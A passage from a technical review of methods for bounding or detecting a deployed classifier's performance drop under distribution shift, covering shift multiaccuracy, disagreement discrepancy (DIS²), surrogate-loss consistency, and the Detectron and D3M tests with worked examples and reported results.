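Stavropoulos leaves the source unweighted and changes what the bound compares. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of f is

SMAE(f) = the maximum over h in H of dis_Q(f, h) − err(h; P).

It is small if f disagrees with each rival on the target no more often than that rival is wrong on the source. All of this is measurable with source labels and unlabelled target inputs. Replacing dis_Q with dis_P gives the ordinary *multiaccuracy error*, MAE(f), which involves only the source. Two inequalities connect these quantities to the target error:

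SMAE(f) ≤ MAE(f) + disc_f(P, Q),

err(f; Q) ≤ SMAE(f) + λ.

The first bound holds because f's disagreement with any other hypothesis is at most disc_f larger on the target than on the source. The second uses the hypothesis h* whose errors on P and Q add up to λ. The target error of f is at most err(h*; Q) + dis_Q(f, h*), and by the definition of SMAE, dis_Q(f, h*) is at most err(h*; P) + SMAE(f). The target error is therefore at most λ + SMAE(f).

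Together, the inequalities give err(f; Q) ≤ MAE(f) + disc_f(P, Q) + λ, with MAE(f) in place of the source error. This substitution matters most when no member of H fits the source well, because a learner restricted to H can't bring its source error below that of the best member, however much data it has. But if the predictor may be randomized, existing algorithms can use an ordinary learning method for H to bring the multiaccuracy error close to zero. The error of the best source classifier is then no longer a separate term in the bound, although it still contributes to λ.

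In the blood-test example, let H contain the four rules that depend only on the test: flag positives, flag negatives, flag everyone and flag no one. The deployed model f flags positives. A random predictor g flags 60% of patients who test positive and 10% of the rest, matching the frequency of illness in each group on the source. On the source, g disagrees with each rule exactly as often as the true labels do, so MAE(g) = 0. Under covariate shift, λ is 0.16 + 0.22 = 0.38.

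| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 16% | 24% |
| Bound from source error, disc_f and λ | 74% | 72% |
| Bound from SMAE and λ | 58% | 48% |
| Actual target error | 22% | 30% |

The random predictor has the better guarantee but makes more mistakes than f in both domains, so a hospital that chose between them by their bounds would choose the worse model.

For any fixed f, multiaccurate or not, SMAE(f) is never larger than err(f; P) + disc_f(P, Q), so replacing those two terms with it can tighten the bound and never loosens it. The new bound still includes λ, which no method can estimate in general without target labels. Stavropoulos also notes that estimating discrepancies can be computationally intractable even for simple classes.

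In the one-dimensional example with thresholds, SMAE(f) is 0.40, so the bound falls from 0.44 to 0.40 if λ is 0. With intervals, SMAE(f) is 0.50, which equals f's error if the labels above 1 drop to 0. Subtracting each rival's source error reduces the influence of rivals that fit the source badly, but it does not exclude them. With thresholds, for example, the rival that determines the 0.40 still has its cut-off at 1.5 and is wrong on 60% of the source.

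## Choosing how rich a class of rival models to allow

Nguyen and colleagues exclude rivals that fit the source badly by considering only the source-consistent set,

H_P = all h in H with err(h; P) ≤ ε,

where the tolerance ε is small but no smaller than f's own source error, so that f belongs to the set. They then look for the largest rise in disagreement with f from source to target:

ξ = the maximum over h in H_P of dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h).

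This is the discrepancy for fixed f, taken over a smaller set of classifiers. It is never negative, because the set includes f, which never disagrees with itself.

Suppose one rule gives the correct labels in both domains and belongs to H. It makes no source errors, so it is in the source-consistent set, and f's disagreement with it equals f's error. Therefore

err(f; Q) ≤ err(f; P) + ξ.

The bound no longer includes the joint error λ, because it now assumes that H contains a rule that is right everywhere, which makes λ zero. A positive ξ means that f would do worse on the target than on the source if the true labels followed at least one of the rules that fit the source labels. It does not prove that f actually does worse there.

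### How much of a shift counts

Nguyen and colleagues prove that

ξ = TV − 2η,

where η measures how far the best rival falls short of an unrestricted classifier on an artificial task. In this task, a coin toss picks either a source input or a target input. For a source input the right answer is f's label, and for a target input it is the opposite label. A classifier does well if it agrees with f on the source and disagrees with f on the target. The error of h on this task is

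½ dis_P(f, h) + ½ (1 − dis_Q(f, h)) = ½ − ½ (dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h)).

The formula for ξ follows in three steps.

1. Within the source-consistent set, the lowest possible error is ½ − ½ξ, by the definition of ξ.
2. An unrestricted classifier does best by disagreeing with f exactly on the inputs that are more probable on the target than on the source. The probability of that region rises by TV, so the error is ½ − ½TV.
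3. The shortfall η is the difference between these two errors, ½(TV − ξ). Rearranging gives ξ = TV − 2η.

The total variation distance does not depend on H, so the choice of H affects ξ only through η. If the tolerance is fixed, enlarging H can lower η but never raise it.

In the one-dimensional example, TV is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.02, every source-consistent threshold agrees with f on the whole target, so ξ = 0 and η = 0.25.

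With intervals, the rule that outputs 1 only between 0.42 and 1 agrees with f on the whole source but disagrees on the half of the target above 1. So ξ = 0.5, the same as TV, and η = 0. As before, f's target error is 0 if the true rule is a threshold, but can be as high as 0.5 if it is an interval.

### When the class is too rich

The table shows ξ for three targets, using the same source and f and a tolerance of 0.02. The last column allows any rule that gives label 1 on up to two separate intervals.

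| Target inputs spread evenly over | TV | Thresholds (VC dimension 1) | Intervals (2) | Two intervals (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

If the true rule is the threshold at 0.4, f makes no mistakes on any of these targets. Thresholds flag none of the shifts as possibly harmful, intervals flag one, and pairs of intervals flag two.

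The bottom row shows how a rich class can raise a false alarm even where the source has plenty of data. The rival that causes it gives label 1 from 0.4 to 0.70 and again above 0.72. It is wrong on only 2% of the source, which is within the tolerance, but all its mistakes lie in the narrow strip that contains the whole target. With 10,000 labelled source examples, about 200 would fall in that strip, all with label 1. An importance-weighted estimate would use those labels and correctly put f's error at zero. The source-consistent set still includes the rival, because it limits only the total number of mistakes, not where they fall.

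If H contains every possible rule, the inputs are continuous and the tolerance is even slightly above f's source error, then ξ is positive whenever the input distribution changes. This is because some region must have become more common, and some rival disagrees with f only on a small part of that region. With such a class, we learn little more from ξ than from a two-sample test, which checks whether the input distribution has changed.

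### When the class leaves out the truth

Suppose a hospital predicts infection from body temperature alone. The correct label is 1 for a fever or an abnormally low temperature, but the deployed model flags only temperatures above 38 °C.

| Temperature | Source patients | Target patients | Correct label | Label from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 36 °C | 1% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 36 to 38 °C | 79% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
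| Above 38 °C | 20% | 15% | 1 | 1 |

The error of f is 1% on the source and 30% on the target. If H contains only thresholds and the tolerance is 1%, f has no rivals, because moving the cut-off in either direction adds mistakes. So ξ is 0, and the bound gives a target error of at most 1%.

If H also contains two-sided rules, which give label 1 below one temperature or above another, its VC dimension rises from 1 to 2 and the source-consistent set now includes the true rule. The true rule disagrees with f on 1% of the source and 30% of the target, so ξ is 0.29, which equals TV. The bound is then 30%, which equals f's target error.

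The source data give some sign of the problem because no threshold fits them perfectly, although a few wrong labels would have the same effect. Importance weighting would also reveal the problem. Of every 1,000 source patients, 10 have a low temperature and a weight of 30, so the estimate would be 30%, but it would depend on only those 10 patients.

Chuang and colleagues express the trade-off in a single inequality. For any set of rivals, which they call check models,

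err(f; Q) ≤ (largest dis_Q(f, h) in the set) + (smallest err(h; Q) in the set).

As with the discrepancy and λ, a larger set can only raise the first term and lower the second. Nobody can measure the second term without target labels. In the temperature example, the two terms are 0 and 0.30 for thresholds, and about 0.31 and 0 for two-sided rules. Setting the second term to zero therefore causes a large error for thresholds but none for two-sided rules.

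Chuang and colleagues used neural networks as check models and required them to produce similar internal features in both domains. When they gave the part that computed these features more layers (six instead of four for digits, twelve instead of six for photographs of objects), their estimates of target error were slightly too high. The total number of layers was not a good measure of richness. With that total fixed, changing the layer at which the features had to be similar changed the target error by up to 19.5% on one pair of digit collections and 10.4% on another.

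### Three complexities

"Model complexity" here can mean the complexity of the deployed model, of the rival models, or of the distinguishers in a test for shift, though people often speak of these as one thing.

| Complexity of | What it affects | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model f | f's error in both domains | Which rivals an evaluator may consider |
| The rivals, H | ξ and the reported bound | f's actual error |
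| The shift detector, G | Which changes a test can find, and how much data it needs | f's actual error and ξ |

ξ depends on f only through the labels f assigns, not on how many parameters f has. So a hospital could use simple rivals to judge a huge network, or complicated rivals to judge a model with a single cut-off. In the one-dimensional example, a detector made of thresholds easily detects the shift, even though ξ for threshold rivals is 0.

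If an evaluator takes the rivals from f's own architecture, replacing f with a larger network also enlarges H. The evaluator then needs more labels to show that a rival's low error on the source sample is not luck. In the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, the number of source labels has to exceed roughly d/ε₀², where d is the VC dimension of H and ε₀ is the margin allowed for sampling error. For d = 1,000,000 and a margin of 0.1, that is 100 million labels.

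### Larger models can do better and still be hard to certify

A larger deployed model often makes fewer mistakes on the target. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) proves this for a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, that the true relation is linear, and that the shift changes how widely the inputs vary in each direction. A shift is "hard" if it moves variation towards directions in which the source inputs vary little.

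They derived the exact squared error for very large networks and data sets. Once the network has more hidden units than training examples, and training puts no penalty on large weights,

target error = E₀ + s × source error,

where E₀ and s do not depend on the number of hidden units. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, s is at least 1 for a hard shift. Adding hidden units lowers the source error, so it lowers the target error by at least as much, and the gap between them does not grow. This gives one explanation for the straight lines that other researchers found when they compared the accuracies of many models.

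The straight-line relationship fails when the network has fewer hidden units than there are examples. If developers use source data to tune a penalty on large weights, growing the network within some range of sizes can increase the error under a hard shift. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that in linear models that fit their training data exactly, extra parameters protect against larger shifts in the many directions with little variation, but not against shifts in the few directions that carry the signal.

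A model can also be simple in one respect and complex in another. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, studied predictions that add a function of simple features to a function of complex ones. Let k be the largest importance weight over all inputs, and k_c the largest weight when only the complex features count. Let r_s and r_c be the errors from learning the simple and complex parts on the source. Under covariate shift and some technical conditions, and leaving out constants and noise, the target error is at most about

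k(r_s + r_c²) + k_c r_c,

compared with k(r_s + r_c) in the standard analysis. With k = 20, k_c = 2, r_s = 0.001 and r_c = 0.05, the bound falls from 1.02 to 0.17. A large shift in the simple features therefore does little damage, even if the rest of the model is complicated.

Simchowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They called a feature simpler if a network could predict it with lower error on new source data. By this measure, the background of a bird photograph is simpler than the type of bird. A bird classifier lost less accuracy when they changed the mix of backgrounds than when they changed the mix of bird types. An evaluator can rank features this way before seeing the target.

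None of these results guarantees how an individual network will perform. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, analysed the same kind of random-feature network. Two networks with independently drawn hidden weights have the same source error, but for either one, a small shift of all inputs in a particular direction roughly triples its error and barely affects the other network. The harmful direction depends on the random draw, so the average performance of such networks is a poor guide to how one of them will respond to a particular shift.

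### How many rivals real networks have

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with nearly the same source error. To find out whether such models perform differently on other data, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

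| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was far more accurate on every target, but its copies still differed much more on the targets than on the source. Source accuracy did not reliably predict which copy would perform best under a distortion.

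Copies with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs that show ObjectNet's classes, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet itself. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4% to 25.3%. With those ImageNet photographs as the source, these increases mean that ξ for a typical copy is at least about 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.16 for BiT. The true values are probably much larger, because retraining with new seeds isn't a search for the most damaging rival. Each copy of ResNet-50 was wrong on 74% of ObjectNet, so the copies shared many mistakes too.

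The same study found similar variation in medical imaging. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed only in how fine-tuning began, but their performance varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

Simple models can have many rivals too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together in groups, and each model used a different selection of variants from the same groups. The models performed about equally well on British test data but varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135. If two variants always occur together in the source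 data, we cannot tell from the labels which one matters. If 30% of target patients have only one of the two, a rule that uses the first variant and a rule that uses the second will disagree on that 30%.

### What guides the choice

No amount of unlabelled data can show that H contains the true rule, so the choice of H needs some other justification. Rosenfeld and Garg rely on simplicity. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error for f, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complex. This argument can fail, as in the temperature example, where a threshold is simpler than a two-sided rule but wrong.

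How simple a rule is also depends on how the inputs are described. A rule for recognising dogs is very complicated in terms of pixels, but it may be linear in the features that a trained network computes. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear rivals on top of the deployed network's own features or outputs. They cite earlier evidence that linear classifiers on such features can be accurate even under large shifts. If the network has also learned from other data, its features may capture distinctions that it would not learn from the source labels alone. But if two inputs have the same features, every rival gives them the same label, so ξ cannot reflect a distinction that the features have lost. Evaluators can vary the features to see how much the bound depends on them.

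The class does not have to contain the exact truth. Rosenfeld and Garg require only that, from source to target, some rival's disagreement with f rises at least as much as f's error does. In the temperature example, a two-sided rule with its lower limit at 36.1 °C instead of 36 °C would give nearly the right bound.

Domain knowledge can justify either enlarging or restricting the class. A clinician who knows that infection can lower body temperature would reject a class of thresholds as too small. For a blood marker whose rise always means higher risk, they could exclude intervals. An evaluator can help by computing ξ for a series of growing classes and showing the expert the first rival that disagrees strongly with f on the target. It is easier to judge whether a rule such as "predict 1 between 0.42 and 1" is plausible than to choose a VC dimension.

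Outside knowledge can matter even when a model has only two unknown numbers. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with transmission rate β and infectious period D. Infections initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. Growth of 10% a day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 days as well as it fits β = 0.6 with D = 2 days. In the standard equations, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Clinical data on how long patients stay infectious would show which forecast to use.

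## Computing a bound with a model trained to disagree

The bounds so far contain a maximum over rival models, which is easy to find for thresholds on a line but not for neural networks. Rosenfeld and Garg's method, DIS² (short for "disagreement discrepancy"), searches for it by keeping the deployed model f fixed and training a rival to agree with f on the source and disagree with it on the target. The upper bound on f's target error is its source error, plus the increase in the rival's disagreement with f from source to target, plus an allowance for sampling error.

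### The bound and its assumption

Suppose a single rule, y*, gives the correct label in both domains, so there is no concept shift. Then

err(f; Q) = err(f; P) + [dis_Q(f, y*) − dis_P(f, y*)].

This holds because f's error is its disagreement with y*, so the bracket equals err(f; Q) − err(f; P). We cannot compute the bracket because y* is unknown on the target.

DIS² replaces y* with a trained rival h and assumes that

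dis_Q(f, y*) − dis_P(f, y*) ≤ dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h).

Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(f; Q) ≤ err(f; P) + [dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h)] + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm)),

where the source error and both disagreements on the right are measured on n labelled source examples and m target inputs that played no part in training h.

The method assumes only that the rival implies at least as large a rise in f's error as the true rule does. In the one-dimensional example, if the correct label drops back to 0 above 1, f's error rises by 0.48. The best threshold rival implies a rise of only 0.42, so the assumption fails and the bound can be too low. The best interval rival implies a rise of 0.50, so the assumption holds.

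The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Each target input adds 0 or 1/m to the measured total. A source example can add 1/n (f is wrong and the rival agrees with it), subtract 1/n (f is right and the rival disagrees) or add nothing. Its range is twice as wide, and the inequality squares the range, which explains the factor of 4. With δ = 0.01, the term is

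- 0.11 for 1,000 examples from each domain,
- 0.034 for 10,000 from each,
- 0.21 for 1,000 source examples and 68 target inputs.

With only 68 target inputs, the sampling term would be 0.18 even with unlimited source data. The term does not include the VC dimension of H, because h is already fixed when the evaluator measures its disagreement on new data. The classical discrepancy has to be estimated for all pairs of classifiers at once, which took billions of inputs for a rich class. Here, a richer class raises the bound only if it contains classifiers whose disagreement with h grows more from source to target.

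### Training the rival

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run f on inputs from both domains. Record either its *features*, the outputs of its last hidden layer, or its *logits*, the raw scores that it computes for each class. Set part of the data aside.
2. Train a linear classifier on the recorded numbers to agree with f on source inputs and disagree with f on target inputs. The weights of f do not change.
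3. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the rival with the largest rise in disagreement on the data set aside.
4. On the same data, measure f's source error, then add the rise in disagreement and the sampling term.

Choosing the largest rise in step 3 can only raise the bound, so the choice is conservative. The calculation uses source labels only in step 4 and never uses target labels.

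Training works by small adjustments to the rival's weights, but a count of disagreements changes in jumps. The usual remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that stands in for the count. For agreement, Rosenfeld and Garg use the standard choice, −log c, where c is the probability that the rival gives to f's label. For disagreement, they propose, up to a constant factor,

log(1 + exp(s − s̄)),

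where s is the rival's score for f's label and s̄ its average score for the other labels. The loss is small when s is well below s̄.

Chuang and colleagues had used log c for disagreement. Because log c falls without limit as c approaches zero, a rival can reach a very low training loss by disagreeing very confidently on a few inputs while agreeing with f on the rest. In Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison, log c produced much smaller discrepancies.

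### Bounds compared with estimates

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² with δ set to 0.01 on 11 collections of images, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and tissue samples from different hospitals. The table covers models trained without methods for making the two domains look alike. "Valid" means the true error was no higher than the stated error. The last column gives the average amount by which the true error exceeded the stated error in the cases where it was higher.

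| Method | Average gap from true error | Valid | Average shortfall when not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (AC) | 10.6 points | 12% | 11.8 points |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| DIS² on features | 28.1 | 100% | – |
| DIS² on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| DIS² on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

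ATC, which counts target inputs with low confidence, comes closest to the true error on average. But it was valid in only 30% of cases, while an estimator that erred equally often in both directions would be valid in about half. ATC usually underestimated the error, and by more as the true error rose. DIS² on logits failed about as often as δ = 0.01 allows, and only by a tiny margin. Much of its looseness comes from the sampling term, because some targets contained only 68 test images.

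For a fairer comparison with DIS², Rosenfeld and Garg added a fixed safety margin to each estimate, learned from the other datasets and tested on the one left out. With a margin meant to make ATC valid 95% of the time, it was valid in 94.4% of cases, and its average gap was 15.0 points, the same as for DIS². When it failed, it understated the error by 8.8 points on average. More data would not remove these failures, because they come from particular shifts rather than unlucky samples. Learning the margin also requires labelled target data from other shifts, and the next shift may not resemble them.

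Someone who later obtains target labels can sometimes prove that the assumption held. Apart from sampling error, the assumption and the bound are equivalent, so the assumption must be true if the source error plus the measured rise in disagreement exceeds the measured target error by a wide enough margin. With 10,000 examples from each domain and a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, that margin is about 7 percentage points. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm the assumption in 55.7% of cases for features and 25.7% for logits. The other cases are undecided, because a bound can be valid without exceeding the target error by that margin.

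### Fewer directions, tighter bounds

The experiment's results for features and logits show the trade-off between rich and poor classes of rivals. A network's logits are linear functions of its features, so every linear rival on the logits is also a linear rival on the features. Moving to logits therefore shrinks H, and the highest attainable discrepancy cannot rise. In the experiment, this nearly halved the average gap, from 28.1 to 15.0 points, but the bound failed in about one more case in a hundred.

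Rosenfeld and Garg expected logits to suffice because trained networks tend to concentrate their information in few directions, often not many more than the number of classes. To see how far they could shrink the hypothesis class, they also tried keeping only the features' top *principal components*, the directions in which the features vary most. They went from all the components to a quarter, a sixteenth and then 1/128 of them. The bound tightened with each cut, but eventually fell below the true error for a large fraction of the shifts. Logits shrink the hypothesis class more selectively, perhaps because they keep the directions that distinguish the classes, some of which may vary too little to be among the top principal components.

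No unlabelled measurement identifies the point where a class becomes too small, but the training run gives a hint. On a rich set of features, the rival quickly reaches its highest agreement with f on the source. On a set that is too small, agreement rises slowly and unevenly. Rosenfeld and Garg summarise this in a score,

(highest agreement) / (agreement after the first pass + all later changes up to the highest, counted as positive).

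If agreement goes from 0.60 to 0.90 to 0.98 in successive passes over the data, the score is 0.98 / (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.08) = 1. If it goes from 0.60 to 0.80, back to 0.70 and then up to 0.90, the score is 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.82. Across shifts, lower scores tended to go with bounds that were too low. Discarding results below a chosen score gave more accurate estimates than using logits, but somewhat less protection against bounds that were too low. The score was the first formula the researchers tried, and they describe it as far from perfect.

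### Features trained to look alike

DIS² does much worse when f is trained with *domain-adversarial training*, which penalises a network if a second model can distinguish source from target data using the network's features. For such networks, the bound from logits was valid in only 75% of cases.

Rosenfeld and Garg could predict this failure from the assumption. Take any rival h and build a domain classifier that answers "target" when h disagrees with f and "source" when it agrees. As in the proof that ξ = TV − 2η, its accuracy on an equal mix of the two domains is

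½ + ½[dis_Q(f, h) − dis_P(f, h)].

A rival with a large rise in disagreement therefore yields a good domain classifier, which adversarial training is designed to prevent. If no classifier of this kind exceeds 55% accuracy after training, no rival can have a rise above 0.10. A model with 5% source error would then get a bound of at most 15% plus the sampling term, even if training had matched every target class to the wrong source class and the true target error were close to 100%.

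When the bound from logits was too low, it was too low by 5.3 points on average, compared with 10.0 for ATC, which was valid in only 18% of these cases. Bounds from the full features were always valid. A hospital can ask a vendor whether training used domain-adversarial methods and trust the bound less if it did. It can't make a similar check for ATC, because the condition ATC needs concerns the target labels.

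### Where the domains overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu argue that DIS² often finds rivals that are more pessimistic than necessary. If an input is equally likely in both domains, the discrepancy is the same whether or not a rival disagrees with f on it, but the two losses still conflict on that input during training. In simulations with two-dimensional data, the resulting rivals disagreed with f on the source as well once the domains overlapped heavily.

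To fix this, they train a domain classifier and multiply each target input's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the input came from the target, so inputs that look typical of the source count less. The proof of the new bound also requires that, within the region of overlap, f makes no more mistakes on the target than on the source, measured as a share of all inputs in each domain.

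That assumption can fail under an ordinary covariate shift. In the earlier example, a tenth of the target inputs move into the strip between 0.40 and 0.42, where f is always wrong. Every part of [0, 1] remains common in both domains, so all of it can count as overlap. The theorem's bound is then f's source error, 0.02, while f's true target error is 0.118. The weights used in practice are less strict. With two classes and an ideal domain classifier, an unrestricted rival still disagrees with f wherever an input is more than about 1.62 times as likely on the target as on the source. Inputs in the strip are 5.9 times as likely, so such a rival would disagree with f there.

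Mishra and Liu repeated most of the earlier experiments. Using logits, the average gap fell from 15.3 points to 11.9, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. That 6.6% failure rate is well above the 1% that δ should allow, and they suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. With domain-adversarial networks, 73.3% of the bounds were valid, so the change did not fix the failure there.

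They also tried one text dataset, using a linear model on top of the language model BERT to label online comments as toxic or not. The source excluded comments marked as mentioning Black people, and the target contained only those. Accuracy was about 75% on the source and 65% on the target. The lower bound on target accuracy was 58% with DIS² and 63% with the new method.

### When training misses the maximum

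Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, find the opposite fault, that training often stops at a rival whose discrepancy is too low. A surrogate loss is *consistent* if, given unlimited data and no restriction on the rival, a rival with the lowest possible loss also has the highest possible discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues prove that the losses in use are not consistent when there are more than two classes.

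To get the highest discrepancy, a rival should disagree with f on every input that is more likely on the target than on the source. Suppose there are ten classes and the rival currently gives them all the same score. Raising the score of f's label by a small amount ε lowers the agreement loss by 0.9ε and raises the DIS² disagreement loss by 0.5ε. These changes are weighted by the input's source probability P(x) and target probability Q(x), respectively. Training therefore raises the score unless Q(x) is more than 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times P(x), so the rival wrongly agrees with f on every input that is between 1 and 1.8 times as likely on the target as on the source. For K classes, the upper limit is (2K − 2)/K, which approaches 2 as K grows. With two classes the limit is 1, and the problem disappears.

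Suppose f sorts photographs into ten classes and is wrong on exactly those taken at night, which make up 40% of the source and 60% of the target. Night photographs are 1.5 times as likely on the target, and this ratio is in the range where the trained rival agrees with f when it should disagree. The measured discrepancy is therefore 0, and the bound is 40% plus the sampling term, although the true target error is 60%. The best rival would disagree with f on exactly the night photographs, giving a discrepancy of 0.2 and a bound of 60% before the sampling term.

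If training misses the maximum discrepancy, the bound comes out smaller and looks like a better guarantee. The bound still holds if the discrepancy that training did find exceeds the actual rise in f's error, which explains how DIS² could be valid in nearly all of the original tests despite this flaw.

Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − c), where c is again the probability that the rival gives to f's label. The combined loss is lowest at c = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), which is below one half exactly when the input is more likely on the target. They conclude that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes. This follows if the rival counts as disagreeing whenever c is below one half, but the rival predicts its most probable class, which can still be f's label. For example, if there are ten classes and Q(x) is 1.25 times P(x), c is 0.44. The loss does not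 depend on how the remaining 0.56 is split among the other nine classes, and if it is split equally, the rival still agrees with f.

Across 130 combinations of shift and model, using the code from the original study, training with the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. Among domain-adversarial networks, the new loss reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. For small values of δ, bounds computed with either loss were still invalid more often than they should be.

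The better search also makes many bounds looser. The table shows results from a further experiment with newly trained models. Each row is a single run, so Marchant and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from any one row.

| Target | True error | Bound, DIS² loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images) | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial frost | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
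| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) with motion blur | 35.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Satellite images from later years | 41.5% | 71.2% | 88.3% |
| Entity-13 (new subtypes of each class) | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |

Across all 17 unaltered targets in that experiment, the number of completely vacuous bounds rose from three to seven. Some of the tightness of DIS² therefore seems to come from incomplete searches. A weak search has the same effect as a smaller class of rivals, so how cautious a bound is depends on the loss and the training procedure as well as on H.

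Marchant and colleagues also altered target images to raise f's error while keeping the bound low, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. When they altered half of the CIFAR-10.1 images, the true error was 35.7%, but the bounds were 20.2% with the DIS² loss and 28.5% with the new one. Rosenfeld and Garg had defended their assumption on the grounds that nobody chooses the target to make f fail, a defense that doesn't cover these altered images.

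## Testing whether a shift is harmful

A hospital deciding whether to keep using a model may only need to know whether the model has become worse, not a bound on its error. Two tests are designed to detect this by counting how often other models disagree with the deployed model f on a batch of target inputs. The count means little by itself, because a flexible model can disagree with f on part of any batch. Both tests therefore repeat the procedure on many batches of source inputs and raise an alarm only if the disagreement on the target batch is unusually high by comparison.

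### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call a covariate shift harmful if several models in a class all do well on the source but disagree more often on target inputs than on source inputs. Their test, Detectron, has five steps.

1. Take f, its labelled training data and a batch of N target inputs. Starting from f's weights, train a rival to give the correct labels on the source examples and any label other than f's on the target inputs.
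2. Stop training early if the rival's accuracy on separate source data falls more than 5 percentage points below f's.
3. Set aside the target inputs on which the rival disagrees with f, and train another rival on the rest. Continue until there are five rivals or no inputs are left.
4. Record the share of the N inputs on which at least one rival disagreed with f.
5. Compare this share with the results of the same procedure on 100 batches of N source inputs that played no part in training f. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those results.

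Each target input has a weight of 1/(N + 1) in training, so the whole batch counts for less than one source example. In principle, training should therefore never make a rival mislabel a source example just to disagree with f on the target.

The comparison in step 5 is essential because the test measures disagreement on the same inputs the rivals trained on. With batches of 50 fresh CIFAR-10 images, the rivals disagreed with f on roughly a quarter to a half of them even though there was no shift. If the rivals train for too long, they disagree with f on every input in either domain, and the test becomes useless.

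A second version of Detectron replaces the count with entropy. For each input, it averages the probabilities from f and its rivals and computes the entropy of the average. It then compares the entropies in the two domains with a KS test. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend this version because it detects more shifts, although the count is easier to interpret.

Testing each new batch requires access to the training data and another round of training. Training five rivals for a medium-sized image network took just under two minutes on one graphics processor, so calibrating on 100 source batches takes about three hours. The hospital can calibrate in advance, but must repeat the calibration for each batch size. Detectron also works with models built from decision trees, which train in seconds.

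With more than two classes, the loss Detectron uses to train classifiers to disagree with the original model has the same kind of flaw as the loss in DIS². Marchant and colleagues found that Detectron detected more shifts with a corrected loss.

The choice of model class affects this test, as it does the bounds. Ginsberg and colleagues give an example with a quadratic true boundary and two shifts, one near the source and one far from it. The test flags neither shift with linear rivals, only the far one with quadratic rivals, and both with cubic or more complex rivals.

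### D3M

Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping another institution's training data, and few hospitals want to train networks on site. Once the model is in use, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a method by Nguyen and colleagues, needs neither the training data nor further training.

The ideal version of D3M searches the source-consistent set for the member that disagrees most with f on a batch of source inputs. It repeats this search for many source batches and then for a target batch, and compares the results. The search is intractable for neural networks, so the practical version draws random labels instead.

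1. *Train.* Give f a final layer that produces a bell curve of possible scores for each class, instead of a single score. The probabilities that f reports are averages over these curves.
2. *Calibrate.* Take a batch of m held-out source inputs, without labels. For each input, draw scores from the curves, divide them by a temperature, convert them to probabilities and draw a label at random. Record the share of the m labels that differ from f's. Repeat this 5,000 times and keep the highest share. Do the same for 1,000 batches.
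3. *Deploy.* Compute the highest share for a batch of m target inputs in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is among the top α of the 1,000 source results, where α is the significance level.

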